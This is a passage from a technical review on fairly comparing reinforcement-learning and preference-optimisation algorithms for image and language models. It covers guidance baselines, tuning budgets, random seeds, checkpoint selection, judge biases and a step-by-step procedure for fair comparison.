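Two of the unclipped losses, PEPG and PAR, have their own ways to keep the policy close to the one that generated the samples. EPG does not, and it is the loss that needed a gradient limit with an SDE sampler. The samples were also nearly fresh, since each round had one or two updates, whereas clipping helped Hou's language model when its data were many updates old. The result is good evidence that this setup can do without clipping, but not that updates can be left unlimited.

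The four losses score similarly, but not every loss works as well. All four are policy-gradient losses that raise the probability of good images and lower the probability of bad ones. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of DiffusionNFT's loss that handles bad images, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

### How guidance changes the apparent gain

In their abstract, Choi and colleagues report an improvement on GenEval from 0.24 to 0.95. The untrained model scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers evaluated the trained models on GenEval with a guidance scale of 4.5. The matching baseline is therefore 0.63, which reduces the gain from 0.71 to 0.32.

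*SGA-Flow-GRPO* reports this comparison both with and without guidance for one path-based method. Training raised the score from 0.63 to 0.95 with guidance and from 0.27 to 0.94 without it. The gain without guidance is about twice as large, but the trained models score almost the same.

On video, the choice of baseline can even turn a gain into a loss. The velocity-matching paper by Choi and colleagues reports scores on VBench, a set of video quality tests, for the Wan2.1 model with 1.3 billion parameters:

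| Model | VBench overall |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no guidance | 76.02 |
| Untrained, with guidance | 83.10 |
| Flow-GRPO | 75.91 |
| DiffusionNFT | 82.95 |
| Velocity matching | 84.13 |

DiffusionNFT scores almost seven points higher than the unguided model and slightly lower than the guided one, but it needs only half as many network evaluations per step as guided sampling. Flow-GRPO didn't improve on either baseline, so on video, path-based training and other training may differ in quality as well as speed. But the choice of rewards had a larger effect than the choice between DiffusionNFT and velocity matching. With velocity matching, three reward mixtures gave overall scores of 71.0, 80.4 and 84.1.

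In the path-based runs with EPG, guidance during training raised GenEval from 0.92 to 0.95 and PickScore by more than a point. Comparing a guided Flow-GRPO run with an unguided ELBO run therefore mixes the effect of guidance with that of the likelihood estimate. Guidance can also make an estimate fail. *MT-EditFlow* (2026) found that Flow-GRPO did not work on FLUX.2, an image model with guidance built into the network, and attributes the failure to inaccurate likelihoods. DiffusionNFT's loss did work on that model.

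Training on finished images doesn't completely remove the mismatch. *GuidanceNFT* (2026) trained a separate network on images from models with built-in guidance, for just 100 updates. On held-out images, that network predicted the velocity more accurately than the model that had generated them.

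## How to compare alignment algorithms fairly

The improvement that Choi and colleagues reported on GenEval shrank by more than half when the untrained image model also used guidance, although their training method stayed the same. Comparisons of language-model algorithms depend just as heavily on how researchers choose settings, repeat runs and measure results. Some of the clearest evidence comes from simulated robots and small classifiers, because they need so little compute that researchers can train them hundreds of times.

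### The best of many settings

Even if a new method is no better than the old one and all its settings are equally good, its scores will vary by chance from run to run. A researcher who tries 24 such settings and reports the best score will, on average, overstate the method's true level by 1.95 standard deviations, assuming independent, normally distributed noise. The last column below converts this overstatement into points, using a standard deviation of 0.83 points, roughly the standard error of an AlpacaEval 2 score for the 8B models that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared.

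| Settings tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 1.82 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| 36 | 2.12 | 1.8 |

With 24 tries, the useless method appears to gain 1.6 points over a baseline that ran once, but the expected gain is zero if the baseline also gets 24 tries. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, say that papers commonly compare a tuned new method with a baseline at fixed default settings. The advantage from extra tries is smaller when both methods have been tuned. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 36 settings for NCA and seven for SimPO, so luck alone would put NCA about 0.6 points ahead. SimPO won anyway, which makes its lead slightly more convincing.

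In practice, settings differ in quality, so tuning usually brings a real improvement as well as a gain from luck. Retraining the best-scoring setting with new random seeds separates the two. In the example, the 1.6 points would disappear.

Equal budgets still leave open how large the budget should be. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting the score to expect from the best of n randomly chosen settings, for every n up to the number tried. Suppose a steady method scored 24, 24.5, 25 and 25.5 at four random settings, and a sensitive one scored 12, 18, 24 and 28. Averaging the best score over every possible choice of n settings gives:

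| Settings tried | Steady method | Sensitive method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 25.5 | 28.0 |

Someone who can do only one or two runs should choose the steady method, but with more runs they should choose the sensitive one. A table that reported only 25.5 and 28 would not show this.

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a neural network at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score when up to about ten hyperparameter settings were tried, and the network did better with more. They also proposed a checklist for reporting experiments, and none of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing reported everything on it.

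Their formula for the expected best score is

Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over the observed scores v and P is the share of observed scores that meet the condition. This amounts to drawing settings with replacement, so the same setting can come up twice. For the sensitive method at n = 4, the formula gives 26.3, although the best of the four scores was 28. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator is biased and derived an unbiased replacement.

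### Choosing the range to search

A comparison can be unfair even when two methods have equal tuning budgets, if the search for one covers the wrong range of hyperparameters. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, two optimisers, which are procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates. Plain SGD uses one learning rate for all parameters. Adam divides each parameter's step by √v + ε, where v is a running average of its squared gradients and ε is a small constant.

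They first repeated a well-known image classification experiment that tuned only the learning rate. SGD beat Adam, and the confidence intervals supported the result. When they also tuned ε, the two optimisers performed about equally. Running more seeds would not have corrected the first conclusion, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of Adam's performance at a poor value of ε.

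The values of ε that worked best for Adam were enormous, and Cooper and colleagues later searched from 10¹⁰ to 10¹². When ε is that much larger than √v, Adam divides every step by nearly the same number, so it behaves like SGD with momentum and a rescaled learning rate. The wider search therefore included a close variant of Adam's rival, which makes the tie unsurprising. Some alignment methods can also match or approximate their rivals at certain settings. For example, RainbowPO's mixed reference becomes SimPO's at one end of its range and length-normalised DPO's at the other. After enough tuning, such a method is unlikely to lose to either, and selecting its best-scoring settings makes a small apparent win likely.

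Cooper and colleagues also propose a check on conclusions from random search. They trained with 200 random settings for each of three optimisers, repeatedly drew small subsets of the results, and counted how often the subsets supported each conclusion. About 79% of the draws contradicted the claim that SGD beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would reject the claim, and one who requires 80% would conclude nothing. The check protects against conclusions that depend on a lucky search, but it can't show that the search range was right.

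### How many seeds

A random seed fixes the random numbers a program uses, so it affects the order of the data and the answers a policy samples. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO on a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If someone had labelled one group "new method", the difference would have looked like a clear result. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper in their review, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

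In a recent example, *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to further train a 4-billion-parameter SFT model that operates simple web pages. None of their 18 main runs was credibly better than the SFT model. The most promising configuration led by 5.1 points on 11 tasks with 25 evaluation seeds each. A McNemar test, which counts only the episodes where exactly one of the two models succeeds, gave p = 0.001.

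That test treats the 275 episodes as independent, but a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. When Gan and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead of single episodes, the 95% interval for the lead extended to zero. They then trained the same configuration with six seeds, and the resulting models averaged 49.7% on the original 55 test episodes, compared with 49.1% for the SFT model. Without the best of the six, the average is also 49.1%.

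The 5.1-point lead and the six-seed average come from different sets of episodes, so comparing them somewhat overstates how much the edge shrank. On the 55 episodes, the promising run had led by 3.6 points, or two episodes. When two results out of two favor the same side, the p-value is 0.5, the same as the chance that two coin tosses match.

Evaluation seeds could not have exposed the lucky run, because they only measure the same trained model more precisely. Verma's handbook makes this distinction when it calculates how many training seeds each method needs. If independently trained runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99. These numbers follow from the standard formula

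n ≈ 15.7 · (σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between training runs and δ is the true gain. With n seeds per method, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

The number of runs needed falls quickly when scores vary less between runs, and pairing runs by seed can reduce the variation further. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained GRPO and a variant called VEPO with the same three seeds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard deviation of these differences was 0.17 points, compared with about 0.76 if the two methods' scores had varied independently, presumably because runs with the same seed share much of their random variation. Three pairs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but VEPO's lead is far larger than that estimate.

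The same paper includes a control that replaces the part of VEPO's weight that depends on the policy's probabilities with a constant. With the same tuning budget, the score fell by about 1.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.2 at 7 billion, out of VEPO's 2.2-point gain over GRPO at both sizes, so extra tuning alone can't explain the gain.

Repeating an experiment with different seeds can support one claim about a method and undermine another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested a GRPO variant, Cue-GRPO, on competition mathematics. On single answers, Cue-GRPO beat GRPO by 1.0 point with the seed used for the main experiment, but lost by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the two other seeds. On the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, it led with all three seeds, by 4.4, 3.4 and 2.3 points. The main seed gave Cue-GRPO its best result against GRPO on both measures, so the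 main experiment overstates even the consistent gain relative to the three-seed average.

The number of seeds needed depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe robot control, found that three seeds were too few to rank the methods it compared. The average confidence interval shrank by more than half from two seeds to three, and by almost half from three to five. With ten seeds, it was still about six times as wide on the hardest tasks as on the easiest.

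### Benchmarks, checkpoints and judges

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, tested a very simple change to GRPO. Their sign advantage is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, whatever the rest of the group did. Groups that are all right or all wrong then still affect training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, and compared the sign advantage with the usual group-normalised one. (They call the latter DrGRPO, although it divides by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO as published does not.)

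With groups of eight, the sign advantage averaged 85.8% over five seeds and the group-normalised one averaged 81.7% over seven. Every sign run beat every group-normalised run. The researchers then tested models from three seeds of each method on MATH-500, a set of harder problems:

| Seed | Group-normalised | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 32.0% | 43.4% |
| 43 | 32.0% | 21.4% |
| 44 | 32.8% | 23.2% |
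| Average | 32.3% | 29.3% |

A paper that reported only seed 42 would have shown the sign advantage winning by 11 points on MATH-500, the harder benchmark. That seed also produced the best sign run on GSM8K, at 93.6%. The three results vary too much to show that the sign advantage is worse on MATH-500, but they don't support a general improvement.

Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. With groups of four and models that always chose the most likely next token, the sign advantage scored 73.8% on GSM8K, group normalisation 28.4% and the untrained model 25.5%. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, the models sampled their answers at random and could write up to 512 tokens. The untrained model scored 81.4%, one group-normalised checkpoint 85.3% and one sign checkpoint 93.2%. Since the untrained model could answer four-fifths of the questions in the second test,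 it probably scored so low in the first largely because of that test's length limit or required answer format. If so, much of the sign advantage's 45-point lead reflects learning to finish an answer properly.

Luck can also affect the comparison through the choice of checkpoint. Gan and colleagues saved their models after every round of training. One run with too high a learning rate scored about 51% after the first round and then fell to between 35% and 40%. Reporting only its best checkpoint would have shown a 1.8-point gain over SFT, even though the run damaged the model. Early stopping can be a legitimate part of a method, as long as both methods have the same chance to use it and the reported score comes from questions that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

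Model judges introduce errors that more seeds don't average out, because the judge's biases are the same in every run. A bias toward longer answers probably accounted for most of ORPO's raw lead over DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, and it made reward whitening look harmful in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Reporting answer length helps readers notice this bias. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments, for example, SimPO scored slightly higher than DPO with answers that were 23% shorter, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain its lead.

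### Borrowed baselines

Taking a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves compute but also imports that paper's code, hardware and test settings. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters. These are average returns over five runs:

| TRPO code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

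PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper and 2,201 on HalfCheetah. Its lead on HalfCheetah is either 262 points or almost 2,000, depending on which TRPO implementation it is compared with. Checking a baseline on one task isn't enough, because the implementation that scored highest on Hopper scored lowest on HalfCheetah.

Even rerunning the same trained model can change its score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested models on five computing clusters, and scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 8 points. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Two evaluation programs gave one model 22.2% and 17.7%, but agreed on another. The AIME has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points.

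They then evaluated published models under one protocol, with ten evaluation seeds for the smallest benchmarks. The Open-RS models, trained with reinforcement learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, had reportedly gained 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Those gains did not hold up on the 2024 AIME, where the starting model scored 28.7% and the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0%, and its gain carried over to the 2025 AIME.

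Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning. However, they compared published models, not matched training runs, and many of the SFT models learned from reasoning written by stronger models. Their result describes the recipes available in early 2025 and can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data.

### Why a gain has no fixed shares

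Papers often ask how much of a gain comes from a new algorithm and how much from other changes. As with PPO's lead over TRPO, the answer can depend on which change comes first. Nie and colleagues' results on GSM8K are a more extreme case:

| Advantage | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Gain from larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-normalised | 28.4 | 81.7 | 53.3 |
| Sign | 73.8 | 85.8 | 12.0 |
| Gain from sign | 45.4 | 4.1 | |

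Making both changes raises the score by 57.4 points. It is correct to attribute 45.4 of those points (79%) to the sign advantage if it is added first, or 4.1 points (7%) if it is added after the larger groups.

The two changes overlap because they address the same problem. When a group is all right or all wrong, the group-normalised advantage gives no gradient. Larger groups make this less common, and the sign advantage makes it less harmful. (The runs with groups of eight also accumulated gradients over more batches and had a shorter answer limit, so the columns differ in more than group size.)

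Let a be the score with neither change, b with only the new algorithm, c with only the new details, and d with both. The new algorithm changes the score by b − a with the old details and by d − c with the new ones. These two effects are equal only if the interaction, d − c − b + a, is zero. Here it is −41.3 points.

The usual ablation, which removes one component at a time from the finished method, would miss most of the 57.4-point gain. Removing the sign advantage lowers the score by 4.1 points and removing the larger groups lowers it by 12.0, so the two components seem to account for only 16.1 points. Adding each component separately to the baseline makes them seem to account for more than the whole gain, because the separate gains total 98.7 points.

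Averaging over the two orders gives the sign advantage 43% of the gain. This divides the credit consistently, but it doesn't predict what any particular user would gain. Someone who already trains with groups of eight should expect to gain about 4 points on this task. Readers can use all four scores together to answer practical questions like this.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps address these problems in the order in which a researcher would meet them.

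1. **Share everything the claim isn't about.** Use one codebase, starting model, dataset, prompt template and number format. Check first that the baseline reaches its published score, as Henderson and colleagues advise, and report the discrepancy if it doesn't.

2. **Fix the tuning budget in advance.** Give each method the same number of random settings, or the same compute if their runs differ in cost. Extend a range when the best setting lies at its edge. Publish the score of every setting, so that readers can calculate the expected best for their own budgets.

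3. **Cross the algorithm with the details.** Run the old loss with the old details, the new loss with the old details, the old loss with the new details, and the new loss with the new details. Tune each combination, because the best learning rate for one may be poor for another.

4. **Separate selection from measurement.** Choose settings and checkpoints on validation questions. Then retrain each winner with new seeds and score it on questions that played no part in the choice.

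5. **Compare in pairs.** Use the same training seeds and test questions for both methods, and report the difference for each seed. If several questions or episodes belong to one task, resample them together when calculating the interval.

6. **Vary the measurement.** Use at least two benchmarks, preferably including one that a program can check. Where a model judges the answers, add a judge from another developer and report answer lengths.

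7. **Report the cost.** Plot scores against compute, including the compute for sampling, because rankings can reverse in longer runs. Plot them against the KL divergence from the reference model as well.

The KL plot can show differences between methods with nearly equal scores. Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO with LN-DPO, their length-normalised version. At their best settings, the two methods' average rewards differed by 0.3%, but LN-DPO's KL divergence was 26% lower. But low divergence isn't always a good sign. Among the best 10% of each method's runs, DPO had the lowest divergence because many of its runs had learned little beyond the SFT model.

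A claim that two methods perform equally needs a separate test, because a nonsignificant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. Gan and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within a chosen margin. With a margin of 5 points, four of their five strongest configurations were equivalent to the SFT model. The fifth, the lucky run, had an interval from 0 to 15 points.

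To check that their training code could produce an improvement, they also applied the same procedure to ten tasks on which random sampling succeeded more often than always choosing the most likely action. The SFT model solved 20% of the episodes, and five of six GRPO runs improved on that, with the best reaching 42%. Broken code is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of improvement on the original tasks.

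Small experiments can follow this procedure with moderate compute. If each of the four combinations in step 3 gets 12 settings, and each winner then runs with five new seeds, that makes 68 training runs. Nie and colleagues' 200-step runs took about 3.5 GPU-hours each with groups of four, so all 68 would take about 240 GPU-hours, plus evaluation. The same design is impractical when each run takes 100,000 GPU-hours. In that case, it makes more sense to test a few important choices at full scale and the rest on smaller models.

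### When less tuning is the fairer test

Comparing methods at their best settings shows researchers what each can achieve. But a method that works without much tuning may better suit someone who can do only three runs, even if its best result is no higher.

Ahrabian and colleagues tested this with DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, on preference data about safety and helpfulness, then used a separate reward model to score its answers to prompts from another dataset. With their best settings, the three methods scored within 0.05 points of one another, on a scale where DPO averaged 1.6. The differences were larger at other settings. In direct comparisons with SimPO, DPO's answers won 47.5% of the time when both methods used their best settings, and 44.3% when both used the setting at the 75th percentile of their runs. Across all the settings tested,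 SimPO and LN-DPO had higher average scores than DPO.

This is good evidence that methods with equal best scores can still differ in practice, but the size of the measured difference depends on the grid. The smallest beta tested for DPO was 0.01, about three times the best value for Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B model. If small betas also suit Phi-3, part of DPO's apparent fragility comes from starting the grid too high. Ahrabian and colleagues say they extended each range until scores levelled off or became very erratic, which reduces this concern. They also tested 24 combinations of SimPO's own hyperparameters and five of DPO's, so SimPO had more chances to reach a high best score by luck.

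Some methods try to reduce or remove the need for tuning. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes several, including β-DPO and ε-DPO, which adjust beta automatically during training, and SimPER, which uses a loss without hyperparameters. The paper notes that all but SimPER mainly reduce tuning without eliminating it. β-DPO, for example, adapts beta to the quality of the preference pairs but adds a data filter with its own hyperparameter. A fair test of such a method would fix its settings once and use them across several models and datasets.

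Another objection to requiring full sweeps is the amount of compute they take. Ahrabian and colleagues' study took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours, more than five times the total for Gorbatovski and colleagues' project. If journals and conferences required that much evidence, few university groups could propose a new algorithm. Less demanding standards would still prevent many errors. Groups can publish every run from an existing search and state how many settings each method received, neither of which takes extra compute. They can also claim only that their complete recipe beat another complete recipe, which doesn't require crossed ablations.

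Implementation details can be valuable to practitioners even when the loss is not new. PPO's code-level optimisations improved its results on simulated robots, and switching to a more precise number format prevented several reasoning runs from collapsing. A crossed comparison would also show practitioners whether a detail helps the algorithm they already use.

Showing that methods are closely related can also lead to better methods. ORPO improved substantially when Gorbatovski and colleagues adapted it to compare it with DPO on equal terms. Lee and colleagues developed faster versions of four existing methods from their common loss for diffusion models.
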